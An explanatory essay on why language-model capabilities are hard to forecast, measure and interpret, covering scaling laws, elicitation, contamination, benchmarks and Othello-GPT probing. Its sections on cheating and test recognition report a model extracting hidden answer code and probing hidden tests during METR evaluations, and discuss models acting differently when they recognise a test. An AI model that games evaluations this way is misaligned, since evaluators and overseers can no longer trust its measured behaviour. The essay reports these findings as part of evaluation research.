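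Abrupt gains in ability are also compatible with a smooth loss curve. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that predicting text consists of many separate skills, and that larger networks can learn more of them. A network might fail a task that needs several of these skills until it has learned the last one. Loss would still decline gradually, because it averages over thousands of skills that networks learn at different sizes. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 improved this way, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

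### The trouble with wrong answers

Smooth progress can still be hard to predict, even on a one-step multiple-choice question. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tracked the results of five model families on individual exam questions to see where predictability is lost.

The researchers began with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. On about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a science test, this number was strongly correlated (above 0.75) with the computation used in training. They then divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the available options, and the share of questions with such a strong correlation fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong reduced the correlations again.

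Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how the probability of the correct option compares with those of the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model is twice as likely to produce the correct answer, yet it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer also has to predict the probability of every wrong option.

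A measure can change smoothly and still be difficult to forecast. Using the Brier score removed the sudden jumps in LaMDA's results in 2023, but the score is difficult to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

### How people's forecasts have fared

Forecasters using their judgement can consider factors that a fitted curve leaves out, such as new techniques and rising budgets. In summer 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best results AI systems would achieve on several benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The best known were MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters had access to experts and extensive evidence, and could win money for accuracy.

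The forecasts were much too low. Bowman reports that the results after one year were well above the consensus forecast for 2024. In early 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, which exceeded the forecast for 2025. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt recalls that the forecasters had thought scores as high as the first year's very unlikely. He and other experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

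The contest itself may have caused some of the error. A participant commenting on *AI Forecasting One Year In* noted that the website limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could enter, and thought this might have affected the MMLU result. Even without the limit, the participant's own forecast for MATH would very probably have given less than a 5% chance to a score as high as the actual 50.3%. Another commenter recalled that the only MATH results available in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 without step-by-step reasoning. Forecasters would have had to anticipate better ways of using models, such as step-by-step reasoning, as well as better models.

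More recent forecasts have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median predictions with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median prediction was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on the RE-Bench benchmark. But on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, they predicted 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. They also underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, by 20 percentage points.

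These forecasts were easier to make than those of 2021 because they covered only one year and started from recent scores on the same benchmarks, such as 24% on FrontierMath. Forecasters were estimating how fast an already visible ability would grow.

Short forecasts can still go wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's mid-January predictions for the year. One was about the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI systems would complete half the time. By early March, it already looked too conservative. The author later decided that another prediction, that AI systems wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had failed too, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results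 suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Most of these errors were underestimates of progress. Expecting more progress than the experts do might therefore improve an estimate of a benchmark score, but it wouldn't help anyone identify an ability that no benchmark covers.

### What formulas can forecast now

Researchers have kept trying to predict abilities as OpenAI predicted loss, and their conclusions differ sharply. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the results of an earlier study of 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to extend the trend to larger models. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much, showed no trend, or jumped.

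The same task could also give different results in two studies. In one study, scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell as models improved, but in another they followed a clean trend. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one of the studies because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, so the 39% isn't an estimate for all tasks. They also think better methods could make such forecasts more reliable.

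Five months later, researchers at Apple reported much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained their own models under controlled conditions and skipped the loss altogether. They related accuracy directly to computation:

−log(Q) = A/C^α

Here Q is accuracy, adjusted so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. This is nearly the same formula that OpenAI used for HumanEval. Across 12 benchmarks, the forecasts for larger models were off by about 2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren.

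The two results can be reconciled. Lourie and colleagues used other people's models and measured ability against loss, while the Apple team kept its data and training recipe fixed. The Apple team's forecasts also extended only to models that used at most 6.7 times as much computation as those in the fit, whereas OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval had covered a factor of at least 1,000. The Apple team also left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance because their results were too noisy, so, like OpenAI, it could forecast an ability only after small models had begun to show it.

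*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far ahead such formulas can predict. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, and tried to forecast how the version trained with the most computation would do on a sample of GSM8K problems. Their formula, modelled on OpenAI's, adds a constant for failures that more computation wouldn't remove. The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation. When the fit used only models below that level, the errors grew and the fitted numbers became unstable.

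Pythia's largest model took roughly a thousandth of the computation Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, so the range may be different for the most advanced models. If it were the same, a developer would have to spend around 1% of a model's cost to forecast its performance on one kind of problem, which is affordable for a test someone has already chosen.

Another approach uses a neural network instead of a formula to forecast accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that learns how accuracy tends to develop by training on the histories of open models. It forecasts from a model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens, which retain some of the information lost in an average. Across 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on families of models and tasks that it hadn't seen. But the network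 is itself hard to interpret, so its more accurate forecasts don't give developers a better explanation of how abilities develop.

These methods mainly forecast the effects of pretraining. Developers now train models extensively after pretraining, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that this training often brings out abilities latent in the pretrained model. Two models trained with about the same amount of computation can therefore differ widely in what they can do.

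## Why does testing a finished model not settle what it can do?

Anyone with access to a finished model can test its abilities instead of forecasting them, but the results can be hard to interpret. Bowman warned that a model may fail at a task it could do with a different prompt, or succeed only by repeating something from its training data. Tests can therefore underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities.

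Bowman considers positive results on well-designed tests much more reliable than negative ones. One reason is that a tester can guard against memorized answers by writing new questions, but nobody can try every prompt that might reveal an ability.

### A late discovery in GPT-3

According to Bowman, GPT-3 had been widely available for several months before people discovered that it could do better by writing out its reasoning. People also seem to have discovered only after training that it could learn a practical task from a few examples in the prompt.

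In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) measured how much adding a single sentence to the prompt could improve a model's answers. They used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. In the ordinary test, the prompt contained a question and a phrase that called for an immediate answer. In the other test, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out some reasoning. Software then fed the question and the reasoning back to the model with a phrase that called for the final answer.

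| Task in Kojima and colleagues' test | Asked directly | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (school math word problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| AddSub (easier arithmetic) | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

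The weights were the same in both columns. The sentence helped most on tasks that take several steps, but didn't help with easy arithmetic or everyday knowledge.

Even the wording used to request the final answer can change a score. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% when asked directly and 54.8% when asked to think step by step. When the researchers replaced the phrase they had tailored to yes-or-no questions with a plain "The answer is", the direct score rose to 54.3%. The large gap between the first two scores is therefore not good evidence of a large improvement in reasoning. Guessing should get about half the questions right, so 12.7% is too low to be a measure of knowledge. Many of the model's replies probably contained no clear yes or no for the software to find.

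The same paper lists results for PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion weights, some of them from earlier studies. All of these are for GSM8K:

| How researchers asked PaLM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 12.5% |
| With solved examples that give only the answers | 17.9% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% |
| With solved examples that show the reasoning | 56.9% |
| "Let's think step by step", taking the most common of several answers | 70.1% |
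| With examples that show the reasoning, taking the most common of several answers | 74.4% |

The search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do is called elicitation. If memory plays no part, each method gives a lower limit on the model's ability:

best score among the methods tried ≤ best score among all possible methods

Trying another method can raise the best score found so far but never lower it, and nobody can tell how far that score still is from the best the model could achieve. Bowman writes that developers have no known way to be sure, when they release a model, that users won't find another surprise like step-by-step reasoning.

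Careful testers now make elicitation part of testing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks. It uses these tasks to choose the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and to fix failures unrelated to ability. The main test uses different tasks, because adjusting the setup on the test itself would inflate the score.

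Some failures do reflect real weaknesses. Bowman cites studies in which models failed at simple tasks such as handling negation, even though the researchers had tried in good faith to get the best out of them. But it can be hard to tell whether a model lacks an ability or has misunderstood the request. Colin Raffel, one of the researchers who collected examples of emergent abilities, told Communications of the ACM that "we can't really decouple" what a model can do from how well it understands a prompt.

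### When a model has seen the questions

A model can also do well on a test because the test was in its training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench, the collection of more than 200 tasks, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-Bench out of its results.

OpenAI deliberately included part of the GSM8K benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematics. GPT-4 then scored 92.0% on the benchmark's separate test problems. OpenAI advised readers to treat this result as between that of a model new to the benchmark and that of a model fully tuned for it. Its comparison also lists step-by-step prompting for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5, which scored 57.1%. The 35-point gap may therefore reflect training on similar problems and a better prompt as well as a stronger model.

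To look for contamination, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from both the test questions and the training data. A program then picked three random 50-character stretches from each question and searched for them in the training data. If it found any of them, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated and recalculated the score without it.

This works well for exact or nearly exact copies and poorly for anything else. Suppose the training data contains a 500-character question with one letter changed near the middle. A random 50-character stretch can start in 451 places, and 50 of these stretches include the changed letter, so each of the three stretches the program checks has an 11% chance of missing the copy. All three miss it about once in 700 times. But if someone rewords the question so that every 50-character stretch contains a change, which takes about one altered word in ten, the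 program will never find it. It would also miss a translation, or a web page that explains the answer without quoting the question.

OpenAI acknowledged that the check can miss a match because of small differences. It can also flag questions wrongly, because it used only the question and its accompanying text, not the answer. An exam question that quotes a famous poem might be flagged because the poem is online, even if the question itself isn't.

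| Multiple-choice exam or benchmark | Questions flagged | GPT-4's score on all questions | Score without flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 82% | 72.7% | 60.0% |
| AP US History | 64% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 39% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| HumanEval (programming, not multiple choice) | 25% | 67.0% | 65.6% |

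When OpenAI left out the flagged questions, scores rose about as often as they fell, so it concluded that contamination had little effect overall. This is good evidence that GPT-4 didn't pass its exams mainly by reciting copied answers, but weaker evidence that memory gave no help, because the flagged and unflagged questions may differ in difficulty. On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64.1% of the flagged questions right and 83.6% of the others. Seeing a question in training is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the flagged ones were probably harder, which could hide some benefit from memory. Some samples were also small, with only ten unflagged questions in AP English Literature.

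Without the training data, outsiders can't repeat the check with a better method.

### The bar exam percentile

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam, around the 90th percentile, and found no contamination in the exam. The dispute over this result, GPT-4's best known, is mostly about which test-takers OpenAI compared GPT-4 with. Martínez (2024) raised that question in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*.

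The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's report gives no source for its figure. The team that ran the exam for OpenAI mentioned only a chart "from a recent exam administration". Martínez found that a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

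| Group that Martínez compared GPT-4 with | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The July figure comes from another Illinois chart. Martínez estimated the other two rows by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. He gives the overall figure for people who passed as the 48th percentile in one place and the 45th in another. The last row is lower because it leaves out people who failed, all of whom scored below GPT-4. Out of 100 first-time test-takers, 62 score below GPT-4. If 27 of the 100 fail, a number chosen here for illustration, then 35 of the 73 who pass score below GPT-4, which is 48%.

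None of this changes GPT-4's score, which a separate paper put at 297, according to Tech Brew (2024). That is enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. Martínez calls the improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive and reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158, but he questioned how the testers graded the essays, which contributed the other 140 points. GPT-4 did much worse on some other writing exams, including AP English Literature, where OpenAI placed it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

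Martínez also found that giving GPT-4 solved examples with reasoning significantly raised its multiple-choice score compared with a basic prompt. Changing the randomness of its answers made no significant difference.

Even a correct percentile would be weak evidence of GPT-4's ability as a lawyer. Martínez argues that GPT-4 has absorbed so much text that it in effect takes the exam with the books open, while human candidates sit it without books. A contamination check can't detect this advantage, because it looks for copies of the questions rather than useful background. The exam's multiple-choice questions also don't resemble lawyers' work.

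### Exploring GPT-4 by hand

Exams and benchmarks measure abilities that someone has already thought to test. Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft, the team behind the unicorn drawing, looked for other abilities in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They gave an early version of GPT-4 a wide range of tasks, including composing a short tune. Communications of the ACM reports that they found it performed similarly to humans, without special prompting, and often much better than earlier models such as ChatGPT.

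An unusual request makes memorisation less likely. Bubeck thought the crudeness of the unicorn was a point in its favour, because "it didn't copy it from the Internet". But GPT-4 could have copied a crude drawing, so the test in which it put back a missing horn is stronger evidence. The team also asked for the unicorn repeatedly while OpenAI was still training the model, which few outsiders could do, and the drawings seemed to improve.

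The main criticism of this approach is that outsiders could not reproduce it. Bowman describes the model as a "private version of GPT-4", so a reader who typed the same request into the public version was testing a different model. Outsiders could not count how often the early version failed, and a few published successes don't show how many attempts the researchers made. The examples suggested abilities that nobody had listed, but measuring those abilities would have required many new questions, fixed scoring rules and a model that other people could use.

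### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, a much newer benchmark, avoids some of these problems. It consists of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The organisation ARC Prize designed the games to be unfamiliar and checked that people can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's flagship model on the same games with two different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used OpenAI's software to condense long conversations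 instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort set for Astra | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

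OpenAI had already learned how much the harness, the software around a model, matters. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI staff recall being "puzzled" when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%, even though they had full access to the model. When they examined its attempts, they found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

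According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a shared setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable because the two scores have different uses. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapter score is closer to what Astra can do for a customer who uses OpenAI's own software. For anyone worried about dangerous abilities, the higher score is safer to plan around.

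Many news reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web admits that it did too. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. ARC Prize doesn't claim that either of Astra's scores shows general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real problems.

### When the model cheats

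METR measures models with a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model should complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert would take. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, the model would complete two-thirds of one-hour tasks and one-third of four-hour tasks.

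In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

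| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for breaking the test instead of doing the work. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so its range extends to more than five years of full-time work.

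METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

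Even without cheating, the choice of tasks affects the result. When METR (2026) introduced a new task suite in January, its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, although the models had not changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

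METR released a further update on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

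The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks make models look too capable, because tests with automatic scoring favour tidy tasks and real work is much messier. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google that show models handling far shorter tasks in practice than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. His argument is compatible with the lesson of GPT-3, because a benchmark can underestimate a model on the tasks it contains if the prompt or harness was poor, and still overestimate how well the model would do on other work.

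### Models that recognise a test

Bowman foresaw another problem, that a model might be able to tell when it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave more carefully than in ordinary use, or do worse on a task than it could.

This weakens even very large tests. If a behaviour never appears in n independent trials, a standard rule puts the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, at about

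3 / n

If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 cases a day across 100 million daily conversations. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in trials as it does elsewhere. If it behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, even a million more trials would show only how it behaves in tests.

A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding anything. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the bad behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, since it might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave well. METR says that testers can't distinguish these two possibilities with the usual pre-release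 tests, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

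## Is it right to say that nobody understands these models, and could anyone?

Two researchers can accept the same findings about neurons, circuits and tests and still disagree about whether "nobody understands these models" is a fair summary. One may think that people have understood the models all along and the other that nobody ever will, depending largely on what each expects an explanation to contain.

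### "They only predict the next word"

The case that people already understand language models starts from the fact that developers wrote the program and chose its objective, which is to predict the next token. If a model does well only because it has stored a huge number of correlations between words, it has no hidden mechanism to find. In a 2023 commentary, David Leslie wrote that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence".

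In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) reply that a simple objective doesn't imply simple processing. Evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet animals defend territories and form social bonds because these behaviors help them do both. The comparison shows that a model could develop elaborate internal processes to predict text, but not that any model has. To find out, researchers needed a case so simple that they knew exactly what the model would have to represent.

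### What Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens naming squares, such as "E6". The researchers never gave the model the rules, showed it a board or told it which squares are next to each other. They trained one version on about 112,000 games, mostly between strong human players, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

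After the model trained on the random games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised whole games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. When they tested this copy on games that included the opening, its error rate was 0.02%.

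A player needs to know where the black and white discs are to tell which moves are legal, so the researchers checked whether the model represented the board internally. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe got at least 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got 1.7% wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model got about 26% wrong.

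A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word. Li and colleagues therefore changed the board inside the model to see whether its moves would change too. They picked a disc to flip and adjusted the activations until the probe read the altered board:

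x_new = x − α × (slope of the probe's error at x)

Here x is the vector of activations, the error measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated this layer by layer, because later layers partly restored the original board. They then compared the model's top choices with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it chose and legal moves it missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without the change. It averaged 0.06 on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, compared with 2.59 without the change. The results on those boards are the most convincing part of the experiment, because the model can't have memorised games that reach them.

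The linear probe failed because researchers had assumed that the model records discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it records them as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so the direction that represents "black" reverses every turn, and a linear probe can't find it. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares, and adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc.

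The board doesn't fully explain the model's moves, however. From about the middle of the game, the model often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also use shortcuts that work when few squares are empty.

### Directions without a coherent map

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven larger language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. Models trained on ordinary text also seem to learn something about the world that the text describes. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) cites research in which the activations for cities and countries formed an approximate map, and those for historical figures and events were arranged by date.

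A model can get nearly every next step right without a "world model", although such results led many people to say that language models build them. Imagine a version of Connect 4 on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is hardly ever full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to argue for stricter tests. In one, they give the model two different sequences that lead to the same situation. If the model has a coherent world model, it should accept the same continuations after both.

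They tried this with transformers that had learned to give directions in Manhattan, and with both versions of Othello-GPT. They also replaced some of each model's moves with other legal ones, as a closed street forces a driver to take another route, and tested how well the model performed.

| What the model learned from | Treated two routes to the same situation alike | Fully valid sequences, no detours | Fully valid sequences, 10% of moves replaced at random |
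|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes in Manhattan | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Random routes in Manhattan | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Random Othello | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The model trained on shortest routes almost always found the shortest route, but a few detours were enough to make it fail. Random routes and random games cover far more situations, so training on them is more likely to make a model track the current position. Even the model trained on random routes did not have a usable map. The map that researchers reconstructed from its directions contained streets with impossible orientations that crossed over other streets.

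GPT-4 showed a similar weakness on puzzles about how three people are seated. It solved every puzzle that had one answer. But when the researchers gave it two sets of statements that allowed the same seating plans, its judgments about which further statements were possible matched in only 21% of cases.

A later experiment tested what a model does with its knowledge on a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force is proportional to

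m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used software to look for the formula that best described the model's answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of them didn't depend on the distance at all. The model could predict where a planet would go, much as Kepler could, but had not learned the law that explains why.

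*Agentic Large Language Models* reconciles these results by distinguishing two senses of "world model". In the weak sense, a model has one if researchers can decode the state of the world from its activations. In the strong sense, the model's representation of the world must also be coherent, affect what the model does and carry over to new situations. The evidence for language models mostly supports the weak sense, though a model may meet the strong one on subjects that its data cover densely enough. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) also distinguishes using a map from making one, which helps in assessing claims that such a model understands the world. A system may reason well with a map it has acquired and still be unable to make a map of somewhere else.

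This is evidence against the claim that knowing a model's objective is enough to understand it. Both versions of Othello-GPT have the same design and the same objective of predicting the next move, but researchers had to test them to learn that only one keeps a coherent representation of the board. The sceptics are right that a model can perform impressively by relying on shortcuts, but nobody can tell from the objective which shortcuts it has learned.

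### Three levels of understanding

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires three kinds of answer. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and its method can illustrate all three.

| Marr's level | What it asks | Haiku adding 36 and 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and why? | Addition, because the sum is the likeliest next text |
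| Algorithmic | How does it represent the problem, and what steps does it take? | One path finds the last digit while others estimate the size |
| Implementational | What physically carries out the steps? | Computer chips that multiply and add stored numbers |

Keller and Eisenmann apply Marr's three levels to language models. People understand the hardware very well, can write down the program as a series of multiplications, and know the training objective. This does not give them full answers at all three levels, because the program is the same for every question. The steps that Haiku uses for addition come from its weights, and nobody wrote those steps down.

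Knowledge is weakest at the algorithmic level. Researchers have worked out the steps models use for some arithmetic and for a few questions that require combining two facts, as well as how small models such as Othello-GPT work. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that current methods usually explain only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons. They place circuit analysis at the algorithmic level and the study of individual neurons at the lowest level, implementation. On that view, knowledge of implementation is also incomplete, because researchers know how a chip calculates a neuron's activation but often not what the neuron is for.

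The computational level is less settled than it looks, because the training objective doesn't show what problem a model is solving in a particular case. One classic psychology test describes a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and asks what someone who has seen only the outside thinks is in it. GPT-3.5 answered such questions correctly. But Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that it often still answered "chocolate" when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn. It may have been matching the wording of a well-known test instead of working out what the person believed. Other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt stated that people can see what is inside a transparent bag, so the models may have been missing that fact. Under these two explanations the models were solving different problems, and their answers alone don't show which explanation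 is right.

Probes can provide a different kind of evidence. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that used activity in the middle layers of the open model Llama-3-8B to classify simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. They infer that a model may have worked out the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. That may be so, but the probe doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers.

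Sean Trott's reviewer and Samuel Bowman could both be largely right, because they were describing different levels in Marr's sense. The reviewer, who thought that the field already knew how transformers work, was describing the program, which people do understand. Bowman was describing the steps that the weights carry out, and it is mostly true that nobody understands those.

### Why full understanding might be impossible

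Bowman also thought any precise explanation of a model's behaviour would be too complex for a human to understand. Yoshua Bengio, the first author of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, went further in an October 2024 talk quoted by the Spanish technology site Xataka. He doubted, for fundamental reasons, that people will ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, although he expected some interesting clues. He had more hope for building AI that reaches its answers through a series of parts that people can interpret.

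Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers something closer to a proof. It relies on a comparison with expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s. Engineers built them by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as if-then rules. Cheng argues as follows:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does on every input.
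3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that nobody can explain, because expert systems could already do the rest.

"Expert system" means different things in the third and fourth steps. In the third, it means any possible set of readable rules, but the evidence in the fourth is about the rules that engineers managed to write down. The failure of those systems shows that interviewing specialists is a poor way to capture what they know. It doesn't rule out a set of rules at least as capable as a language model, such as one that a program might extract from a trained model.

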